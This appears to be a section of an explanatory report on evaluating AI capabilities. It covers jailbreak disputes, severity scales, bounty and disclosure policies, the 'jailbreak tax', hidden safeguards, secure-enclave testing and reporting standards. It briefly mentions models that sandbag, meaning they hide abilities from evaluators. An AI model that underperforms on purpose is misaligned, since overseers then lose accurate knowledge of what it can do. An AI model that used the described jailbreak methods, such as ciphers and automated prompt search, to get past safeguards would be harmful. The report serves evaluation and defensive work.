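In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two commercial models after a dispute over a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government responded with export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

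Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but at least one outside expert also saw little danger. Willison (2026) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* in which Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read the government's report, said the model was working as intended for cyberdefense. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

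Anthropic has since published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond the attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. A jailbreak that adds no ability gets the lowest overall grade, whatever its other scores.

One of Anthropic's examples is a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, this would have been a severe jailbreak. Today it would score zero for added ability because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A judge like the one in the Shamsi study could give the model's answer the same harm rating in both cases.

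Anthropic drafted the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system that also considers added capability, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

### Should evaluators run these searches?

Evaluators have good reason to search for jailbreaks, because a fixed list of harmful questions doesn't show what happens when a user keeps trying. With the starting prompt, Qwen3 8B's average harm rating of 0.090 looked safe, but the search showed that it could rise quickly.

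Developers can also fix the weaknesses that testers find. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the company's classifiers, automated systems that detect and block jailbreaks. The testers built a program that improves attacks step by step and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one that worked on many harmful requests. Anthropic used the result to improve its safeguards. Another universal jailbreak they found led the company to redesign the safeguards' architecture rather than block that one attack.

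Davies's results suggest that such work helps. The time experts needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although the testers still broke every system they tried. Davies also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks, so developers can't expect more capable models to be harder to jailbreak without this work.

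A successful attack can remain useful after developers fix the weakness it exposed. Agrawal and colleagues suggest keeping prompts from adversarial searches as tests for later versions of a model, or using them as data for safety training. But fixes have drawbacks. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

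Testing by people alone takes a lot of time, and an optimizer could try many more prompt variations. Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

One reason for caution is that the optimizers are free software and a search can cost less than $100. The user doesn't need the model's weights or much skill at writing prompts. Anyone who gets a copy of the winning prompt can reuse it without running the search. The prompt might also work on other models, as some of GEPA's prompts for ordinary tasks did, but Shamsi and colleagues did not test this for their prompts.

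How much a search adds to the danger depends on what attackers can already do. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. They also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Attackers like these don't need a new optimizer, but automation could help people who lack the patience or skill to search by hand.

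The main argument for searching is weaker when a model's weights are public, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. The search also adds less risk, because someone who has the weights can remove refusals by fine-tuning. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can update the safeguards and may notice an account that sends hundreds of similar harmful requests.

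Most of these concerns are about releasing working prompts, not about running a search with the developer's knowledge. A policymaker would learn just as much from the average ratings in the Shamsi study without seeing any of the prompts.

### Who may test a model?

Government institutes have had some of the closest access. Anthropic gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI versions of its models with safeguards ranging from none to full, along with helpful-only versions for measuring ability and grading harmful answers. The testers also received design documents and could see the classifiers' scores as they worked. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls this depth of access necessary and notes that OpenAI provided it too.

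These arrangements are voluntary. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected US organizations without first giving it to AISI. AISI can still test the model, but it lost the chance to find problems before release.

Independent researchers can apply to a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a confidential set of biology questions. Anthropic grades the answers for accuracy as well as detail, unlike the judge in the Shamsi study. Participants get free access to a model but may use it only for authorized testing.

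OpenAI has a similar program for biology, open only to approved applicants, and doubled its top reward to $50,000 in July (OpenAI, 2026). Its public bounty for other safety problems excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026).

Researchers who test commercial models without permission take a legal risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that trying to get harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, and that the legal protections for ordinary security research may not apply. They report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programs those companies have for reporting flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

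### What may testers publish?

Anthropic and OpenAI both require participants in their biology programs to sign nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic forbids participants to reveal any jailbreak without its consent, even after the company has fixed it. Under OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that testers should keep working prompts secret, but object to confidentiality agreements with no time limit. A jailbreak may affect several companies' models, and it isn't clear whether a participant may warn the others. The companies also grade the reports themselves by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to understate flaws that would embarrass them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that still protect full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their findings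 in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a researcher outside these bounties has no safe way to report a jailbreak concerning biological weapons. That claim seems too strong for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats.

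Anthropic has looser rules for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, publish the findings after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. The program doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the looser rules to pressure on Anthropic after the June dispute rather than to a difference in risk.

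Publishing a jailbreak can make it more dangerous. On Anthropic's draft scale, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero for how easily attackers could find it, while a public one gets the maximum score.

Developers can explain what went wrong without releasing a working attack. Anthropic's 2025 account of the government tests lists the kinds of weakness and some of the repairs, but not the prompts. Shamsi and colleagues included examples of harmful answers, under a content warning. In their ethics statement, they recommend access controls and monitoring for anyone who uses these methods, but don't say whether they told the four developers about the results before publishing.

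More outside testing will also mean more reports to check. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI support bounties for these flaws but warn that sorting and managing reports could take considerable work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Automated search could add to that work by producing many variations of one jailbreak.

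Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to receive reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected developer. CERT/CC, a coordination center at the Software Engineering Institute, has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC. The tool is at an early stage, and developers don't have to respond to the reports.

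## How do refusals and safeguards distort a capability score?

Counting refusals as wrong answers mixes a model's ability with its tendency to refuse, and leaving them out doesn't separate the two either. Safeguards outside the model can distort the score further by blocking an answer, passing the question to a weaker model, or weakening the answer without notice.

### Counting the refusals

Suppose an evaluator gives a model the same 100 questions on a dangerous subject with two different prompts.

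| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 40 | 10 |
| Answered correctly | 35 | 45 |
| Answered wrongly | 25 | 45 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 35% | 45% |
| Accuracy over answered questions | 58% | 50% |
| Possible accuracy without refusals | 35–75% | 45–55% |

For prompt A, let q be the share of the 40 refused questions that the model would have answered correctly. If its other answers stayed the same, its accuracy without refusals would be

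0.35 + 0.40q.

Counting refusals as wrong assumes that q, the share of refused questions the model would have got right, is zero. On a test with four options per question, guessing alone would make q about 0.25 and raise the score to 45%. Leaving refusals out assumes that the model would do as well on the refused questions as on the others, which makes q 0.58. But a model trained to refuse dangerous requests probably refuses the questions that matter most to the safety decision, and its success on milder questions may not predict its success on those.

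Neither 35% nor 58% is the capability ceiling. Even 75% isn't an upper limit, because a better prompt might also correct some of the 25 wrong answers.

The two ways of scoring also rank prompts differently, which matters in a prompt search because the optimizer will exploit whichever score it is given to maximize. If it maximizes accuracy over answered questions, it may choose a prompt that tells the model to answer only when certain. A model that answered five questions correctly and refused the other 95 would score 100%. If refusals count as wrong, the optimizer can raise the score by finding prompts that make the model refuse less, as in a search for jailbreaks.

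All of this assumes that the evaluator can recognize a refusal, which is harder when a judge model does the grading. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small open models on harmless tasks and then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Some models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions kept giving one-character or one-word answers, even to requests for harmful advice. The judge, Llama Guard, rated many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, although they showed a lack of ability rather than a lack of safety.

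Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing the training settings by accuracy on a task with checkable answers, and measuring ability and coherence alongside safety. They also found that scoring compliance and scoring harm led to different conclusions about the same models. A model can comply with a request without giving useful help. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the errors may be rarer with leading models, but an evaluator who fine-tunes a model to stop its refusals could have the same problem.

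### The jailbreak tax

An outside evaluator who can't get a helpful-only model might use a jailbreak to get past the refusals, but a jailbreak can also make the answers worse. In 2024, Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT, a benchmark that grades jailbroken answers on whether the model refused and on how specific and convincing the answers are. They found that adding jailbreaks to ordinary academic questions lowered models' scores.

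To measure this loss, a researcher needs questions with known answers and a version of the model that doesn't refuse them. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got both by making models refuse harmless questions about biology and mathematics. They used a system prompt, fine-tuning, or mathematics problems reworded to mention things like bombs. They kept only the reworded problems that the model could solve when the same problem was about unicorns or magic potions, so that strange wording alone would not explain a wrong answer.

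They then applied eight jailbreaks and calculated the "jailbreak tax",

(A₀ − A₁) / A₀,

where A₀ is the original model's accuracy and A₁ is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answered. If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%.

The tax varied widely, reaching 92% in the worst case. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of grade-school mathematics problems. Under PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, it lost 91% of that accuracy and solved only about 8%. PAIR resembles a prompt optimizer, but its objective rewards any compliant answer, whether right or wrong. Fine-tuning away the refusals reduced accuracy only slightly, as did filling the prompt with examples of compliance.

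A jailbreak's success at getting answers did not predict how much it lowered accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack got answers to more than 99% of the reworded problems, yet jailbreaks lowered accuracy by up to 26%. An evaluator who saw the refusals disappear could easily have mistaken the reduced score for the model's full ability.

The tax formula can understate the tax because A₀ covers all the questions, but A₁ covers only those the jailbroken model answered. One jailbreak with a low measured tax got the model to answer fewer than 20% of the biology questions. If those questions were easier than the rest, the true tax was higher than the formula showed.

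### A smaller tax for stronger models

Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that larger Llama models lost less capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, did find this pattern in Claude models. The researchers tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards, on five sets of harmless science questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result. No single way was best for more than a fifth of the jailbreaks, so an evaluator who tests a jailbreak with one fixed prompt may overstate the loss of capability.

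The table gives accuracy in percent on three of the tests, first without a jailbreak and then averaged over the jailbreaks. WMDP Bio mostly tests recall of biological knowledge, while CloningScenarios consists of questions about multi-step DNA cloning.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | WMDP Bio | CloningScenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6 → 39.1 | 82.2 → 55.1 | 57.6 → 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2 → 56.6 | 86.4 → 77.8 | 66.7 → 48.4 |
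| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3 → 68.5 | 88.5 → 82.4 | 75.8 → 62.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4 → 87.3 | 89.9 → 87.8 | 97.0 → 73.2 |

Across all five tests, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. Much of the difference comes from the 19 jailbreaks that put the question in a cipher, because stronger models are better at decoding. This may explain why the earlier study found something different. The attacks that reduced accuracy most in that study reworded the request, and a stronger model can't recover information that the rewording has removed.

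Opus 4.6's average loss was small, but it lost almost 24 points on CloningScenarios. In a preliminary test of longer biology tasks, in which an agent used tools and delegated work, nine jailbreaks lowered the score of a helpful-only Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. These results are uncertain because the agents often dropped the cipher partway through, and better-adapted attacks might lower the score less.

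The strongest attack on Anthropic's filters, an automated search called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, lowered Opus 4.6's score on the question sets by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less useful to an attacker.

Uncertainty about the size of the jailbreak tax is a problem for an evaluator even when the tax is small. If a jailbroken model scores 50%, its accuracy without the jailbreak would be about 53% if the tax is 5%, but 83% if the tax is 40%. To know which is right, the evaluator needs the score of a version that doesn't refuse, and anyone with access to that version doesn't need the jailbreak. A high score after a jailbreak is still good evidence that the model has the ability, but a low score is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

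### What a helpful-only model can still hide

A helpful-only version of the model provides a baseline for estimating how much refusals lower the score. Suppose that in the example above, the helpful-only version answers all 100 questions with prompt A and gets 64 right. The safeguarded model's 35% then probably underestimates its capability by about 29 points, mostly because of refusals.

However, the helpful-only version has different weights from the model the public will use, and the training that removed its refusals may also have changed its ability. An evaluator can check for this by giving both versions harmless questions of similar difficulty. Nikolić and colleagues ran this kind of check on the models they had trained to refuse mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.6% on social science and humanities questions before this training and 84.6% after it, so the training had not noticeably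 damaged its other abilities.

A model may still withhold information without openly refusing. It might leave out an important step or give a vague answer, which the grader would mark as a mistake. Reading a sample of the wrong answers can reveal this, although an omission may look the same whether the model withheld the step or couldn't produce it.

Removing refusals doesn't rule out sandbagging by the model itself. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, training against refusals did not restore the hidden ability of either sandbagging model.

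A helpful-only test also does not measure what an ordinary user could get from the released product. To measure that, an evaluator has to test the complete system with its safeguards on.

### Claude Fable 5 and the hidden limits

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security organizations. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

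A capability test through the public product could therefore give a badly wrong score. Because most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8, a biology score for "Fable 5" would largely have been a score for Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's hacking tests, with the classifiers set to block requests rather than pass them on, Fable made no progress. Yet Anthropic described Mythos 5, the same underlying model, as having the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world. An evaluator could at least see these interventions and count them separately.

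Anthropic described a fourth safeguard only in the 319-page system card, leaving it out of the launch announcement. It covered requests about frontier AI development, such as building systems to train large models or designing AI chips. The original text, which Willison quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, said that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable would not switch to another model.

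Instead, Anthropic planned to make Fable itself less effective. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the card's list of methods, which included changing the user's prompt, light fine-tuning and "steering vectors" (numbers added to the model's internal activity to shift its behavior). Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

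Anthropic's reason was that recent models could speed up AI development. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the ban mainly restrained people willing to follow it. Anthropic therefore enforced the ban by technical means, hoping to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that users could get a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it, so they could not tell a real failure from an intervention. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access to a research tool "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else.

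Some critics accepted restrictions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts Anthropic's right to impose the visible safeguards but calls the hidden safeguard the damaging part. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic can legitimately keep others from using its model to build frontier systems, but calls the secrecy a serious mistake.

Anthropic quickly reversed the policy. On June 10 it told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff". By June 11 it had revised its *System Card* (2026) to match, and flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8. It warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

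The hidden version would have been especially harmful to measurement. In the table of 100 questions, the evaluator can see the 40 refusals and so knows that the score could be anywhere from 35% to 75%. If the system had instead given weakened answers to those 40 questions and got them all wrong, the evaluator would have seen 35 correct answers and 65 mistakes, which would have looked like an ordinary score of 35%.

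### Why a public prompt search can't settle the question

A prompt search through a public interface tests everything between the user's text and the reply, including filters, added instructions and any switch to another model. Suppose such a search never gets a good answer about designing AI chips. The model may lack the skill, or a hidden safeguard may be weakening every answer on the subject. If the weakened answers look like those of a less capable model, the results of every prompt will fit both explanations, so a longer search would not show which is correct.

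A failed search is even less informative than usual when a hidden safeguard may be blocking the requests. In the earlier formula for what a failure shows, d is the chance that the search finds a working prompt if the ability exists. A hidden safeguard that catches every version of the request makes d zero, so the failure should not change the evaluator's estimate of whether the model has the ability. Real safeguards miss some requests, and a search might find one that gets through. But the evaluator would then be using a jailbreak, which may lower the model's performance by an unknown amount.

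A tester can sometimes find signs of an intervention, for example by giving the system pairs of equally hard problems that differ only in whether they mention training a large AI model. A consistent gap in scores would suggest that the topic triggers a safeguard, though the gap could also come from the model's own training. No gap would prove little, because the detector might respond to the technical content and flag both versions, or might not apply to the tester's account. With Fable's original limits, more than 99.9% of organizations should have noticed nothing unusual.

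Hidden limits may improve security. An automated jailbreak search can use a visible block as feedback, revising the prompt until the block disappears. If the system silently gives a slightly worse answer instead, the attacker has trouble telling which revisions helped. An evaluator's prompt search loses the same feedback, so a developer that hides its safeguards from attackers needs another way to tell testers about them.

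### Better access for outside testers

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers often get limited access to the model, little information and not much time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to provide "appropriate" access but doesn't define that term.

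A tester who wants to separate ability from willingness needs a helpful-only version of the model and enough time to tune prompts for it. To interpret a score from the protected system, they also need a record of which safeguards acted on each question and which model answered it. The developer should keep both versions fixed during the test, since a safeguard update could look like a change in ability. Permission to fine-tune the model would help with sandbagging. Apollo Research (2026) argues that dealing with evaluation awareness also requires "white-box" access, which lets evaluators examine a model's internal workings.

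Such access is easier to arrange if developers don't have to hand over their weights and evaluators don't have to hand over their test questions, which could end up in training data. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot meant to protect both. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call it the first such test of a company's private frontier-class model.

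The pilot used a secure enclave, a computer whose hardware encrypts everything in memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. According to Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, a test runs as follows:

1. One party starts the enclave, which produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.
2. Both parties check the fingerprint against the software they expect.
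3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each party reviews the other's code, parts of which may be hidden, and the enclave runs it only if both approve.
5. The enclave releases the results to whoever the parties agreed should get them, then shuts down.

Two evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used questions that no model had processed before, covering weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own set of questions on harmful content. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute had used only the old model GPT-2 and five sample questions, all of which were public.

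The pilot shows that the method can work, but Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. Google's model depended on proprietary code that the evaluators could not fully inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Google's services signed and verified the fingerprint, so the evaluators still had to trust the company they were testing. The model was small enough to run on a single processor, but the largest models would need many connected machines. The main bottleneck was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. Trask and colleagues published no scores, so the pilot provides no evidence about what the model can do.

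Even a flawless enclave would not reveal whether a score reflected a model's full capability. Its rules prevent hidden code from sending the questions out, but not from weakening the answers. A steering vector, for example, needs only addition, which any model's code has to perform. Light fine-tuning would be just as hard to notice, because the evaluator never sees the weights. The developer also chooses which version of the model to upload. If that version refuses 40 of 100 questions, the evaluator will get the same ambiguous score as before.

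## How should an evaluator run and report a prompt search?

Government guidance now lists automated prompt search among the accepted ways to prepare a test. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lets evaluators improve prompts by hand or with "LLM-based prompt optimisation", in which a language model rewrites them. The Network consists of the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan. The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests.

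### Splitting the questions

The Network calls it "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" to tune a prompt on the questions that produce the final score. It recommends dividing a test into three sets that share no questions:

- an exploratory set of 2 to 5 questions, for trying things out by hand and reading the answers
- a tuning set with about 70% to 80% of the questions, for comparing prompts and settings
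- a held-out set with the remaining 20% to 30%, which the evaluator leaves alone until the tuning is over

An optimizer such as GEPA splits the tuning set again, because it needs some questions for feedback and others for validation.

On a small test, these percentages leave few questions for the final score. An evaluator with 100 questions would hold out about 25, and a score of 50% on those would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. With 1,000 questions, the evaluator would hold out 250, and the margin would be about 6 points. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that a very large test doesn't need to use 70% of its questions for tuning.

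An evaluator with few questions cannot split them well between tuning and final scoring, because a smaller tuning set makes the search more likely to miss the best prompt, and a smaller held-out set may give a result too imprecise to act on. Tuning on a similar public test and saving all the private questions for the final score may help, although the winning prompt may then fit the private questions less well.

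### Keeping a record

The Network asks evaluators to document every change to a prompt or setting, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also record the settings they tried and discarded. An optimizer can log all its prompts and scores automatically, but it selects prompts only by score, so the evaluator still has to read the winning prompt to find out what changed. The number of rejected prompts is also worth reporting, because luck tends to inflate the winning score more when there are more candidates.

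Complete logs should cover the tested model and any judge model, along with the model version, the code version and the company that served the model. Providers may run the same model with different numerical precision or limits on prompt length, which can change its ability. The Network suggests using the exploratory set to check that scores roughly match published ones. That set has at most five questions, so the check would catch only a serious fault.

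Evaluators should also state whether safeguards were on or off, and why. If they tried jailbreaks, they should describe the methods and results. The Network gives reducing refusals as a legitimate reason to adjust a prompt, but its guidance does not cover tests of safeguards. Because a search for accuracy can also produce a jailbreak, evaluators should report the refusal rates for the starting and winning prompts. If refusals fell sharply, they should record the search as a jailbreak attempt.

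The Network's advice does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still claim far too much for the final score. A draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), AI 800-2, does have a section on analyzing and reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026, and describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The Network's July guidance still cites this draft.

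The UK's protocol puts more weight on planning. AISI has its researchers establish a baseline, decide on the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also report negative results, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat failed work. This also matters for prompt search because a team that ran five searches and reported only the best would make its method look more reliable than it was.

### Which failures to fix

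METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, published guidelines in 2024 that sort failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- "Spurious" failures have a simple fix that works on almost any task. Examples are refusals, cut-off instructions, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of its token budget left.
- "Real" failures have no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a difficult technical concept or lose track of information from earlier in a long task.
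- "Tradeoffs" have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step, for instance, may run out of tokens.

The evaluator works through all three on a development set, which serves the same purpose as the Network's tuning set. In the final test that follows, METR still allows the evaluator to correct for spurious failures, but not real ones. The evaluator can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch the run and continue, or count the run as a success.

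Counting refusals as successes reverses the usual practice of counting them as errors. The model in the earlier example answered 35 of 100 questions correctly and refused 40, so METR's rule would allow a score of 75%, the top of the possible range for that prompt.

An evaluator who makes repairs after the final test could abuse them by calling almost any failure spurious, so METR sets some conditions. An attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject should be able to spot and correct a failure that comes from the model's habits, and the same mistake should appear several times, mostly in the same direction. Repairs should never lower the total score, and METR treats a significant fall as evidence that someone is gaming the test.

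These categories also help an evaluator decide when an optimized prompt supplies an ability instead of revealing it. METR considers a missing fact spurious if one piece of text could supply it for every task, such as today's date or an explanation of how the tools work. A missing fact that matters only for particular tasks is a real limitation. By this standard, an evaluator can accept a winning prompt that explains the answer format, but not one that describes how a particular virus behaves.

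METR also has a rule for when to stop. The evaluator must have fixed or patched all spurious failures. They must also have dealt with either every major type of failure, or the five most important types and then seen new ones appear. An optimizer normally stops when its budget runs out. If many of the remaining errors are still formatting mistakes at that point, the search ended too early.

METR had not run a full evaluation with this method when it published the guidelines, and it called its recommendations "reasoned guesses". It suggests trying the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are already known, and perhaps on a password-locked model.

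### The same prompt or the best prompt?

Suppose model A scores 52% and model B scores 44% on a test when both use the same prompt. After a separate prompt search for each model, A scores 55% and B scores 63%. Model A is the better choice for a customer who plans to use the shared prompt. But if the developer's threshold for a dangerous ability is 60%, only B has crossed it.

The Network proposes scoring every model the same way but choosing prompts according to the purpose of the test. A prompt that suits a model badly gives little information about what that model could do, so when the aim is to find the most a model can do, each model should get a prompt that suits it. A threshold test doesn't require identical prompts, because it compares each model with a fixed number rather than with other models.

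Comparing models fairly is harder when an evaluator wants each model's best performance. Each should get the same optimizer, questions and budget, but the model that rewrites the prompts may still be better at correcting one model's mistakes than another's. Similarly, if an evaluator wrote last year's prompts by hand and uses an optimizer this year, some of the apparent progress will come from the optimizer. The evaluator can measure how much by running the same search on last year's model.

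Prompt search can also make a test less realistic. The Network recommends test conditions close to those of actual use, and few people would write the 2,000-word prompt that an optimizer might produce. Such a prompt is suitable for simulating a well-resourced attacker but not a beginner. An evaluator can report the scores for both the default prompt and the best one with little extra work, because the search needs a baseline anyway.

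### What developers have to do

The most specific legal standard for elicitation comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers don't have to sign the code and can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission was due to start enforcing the Act for general-purpose AI models on August 2, 2026.

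According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires signatories to evaluate models with elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimize both underelicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. Examples include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools, scaffolds and more computation when the model answers. The Network points out that the same appendix requires evaluations to be reproducible.

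It is unclear whether "state of the art" now includes prompt optimizers. The EU belongs to the Network, whose guidance mentions them, so a signatory could hardly argue that the method is obscure. But the guidance presents automated search as an optional alternative to working by hand. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also allows a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. For a small model that fails even the easiest questions about a dangerous subject, a few hand-written prompts might be enough.

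Companies' policies are less specific about elicitation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, including capability evaluation results for each model covered. Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, but sets no standard for prompts, search budgets or fine-tuning.

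The policy requires Anthropic to seek external review if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. The reviewers must know how evaluations can mislead, and they comment publicly on whether the evidence is adequate. They could point out a weak prompt search if the report describes the search in enough detail.

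Time pressure can also weaken elicitation. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late and found that the delay had improved their quality. It then extended the maximum interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed elicitation.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to disclose the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations in each area it tracks and its reasons for deploying a model. A developer could meet these terms without explaining how it chose its prompts. OpenAI's rewrite of its framework may change the terms.

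Loose wording in these policies can affect more than the companies that wrote them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act.

### What a report should disclose

STREAM is a voluntary standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. For most items, it defines a minimum level of disclosure and a higher level that earns full credit. It rates only the reporting, so a poor prompt search could earn full credit if the developer described it completely.

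Three of its requirements concern elicitation. The report must identify the exact model version and explain how it differs from the one released. It must list the safeguards that were active and any attempts to get around them. For full credit, it must also describe how much effort went into those attempts, or explain why there were none, and indicate how much refusals affected the results.

The third requirement covers the elicitation methods. Listing the prompts, tools and scaffolds meets the minimum. For full credit, the evaluator must also explain how they designed the prompts, with examples if possible, and report the limits on tokens or time and the settings that control randomness in the answers. For an automated search, a useful account would name the optimizer and the rewriting model and give the starting prompt, the number of candidates and the tuning score.

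McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing a model both with and without its safeguards. They cite an OpenAI model that scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the training that removed its refusals also lowered its scores. An evaluator who ran a prompt search only on the version of such a model without safeguards could underestimate what the version people use can do.

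The best prompt found in a search may be too dangerous to publish, especially if it also works as a jailbreak. STREAM lets developers withhold sensitive details if they share those details with an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

Under STREAM, a developer should also report uncertainty estimates, the number of test runs, and results under other conditions, such as different safeguards or tools. The developer should explain which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, whether it registered in advance what would prove it wrong, and how much time it had to interpret the results before release.

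Some of STREAM's sample wording shows why such details matter. It describes generating five answers to each question and keeping the highest-scoring one. Choosing that answer requires an answer key, which someone seeking help with a biological protocol wouldn't have.

### A worked report

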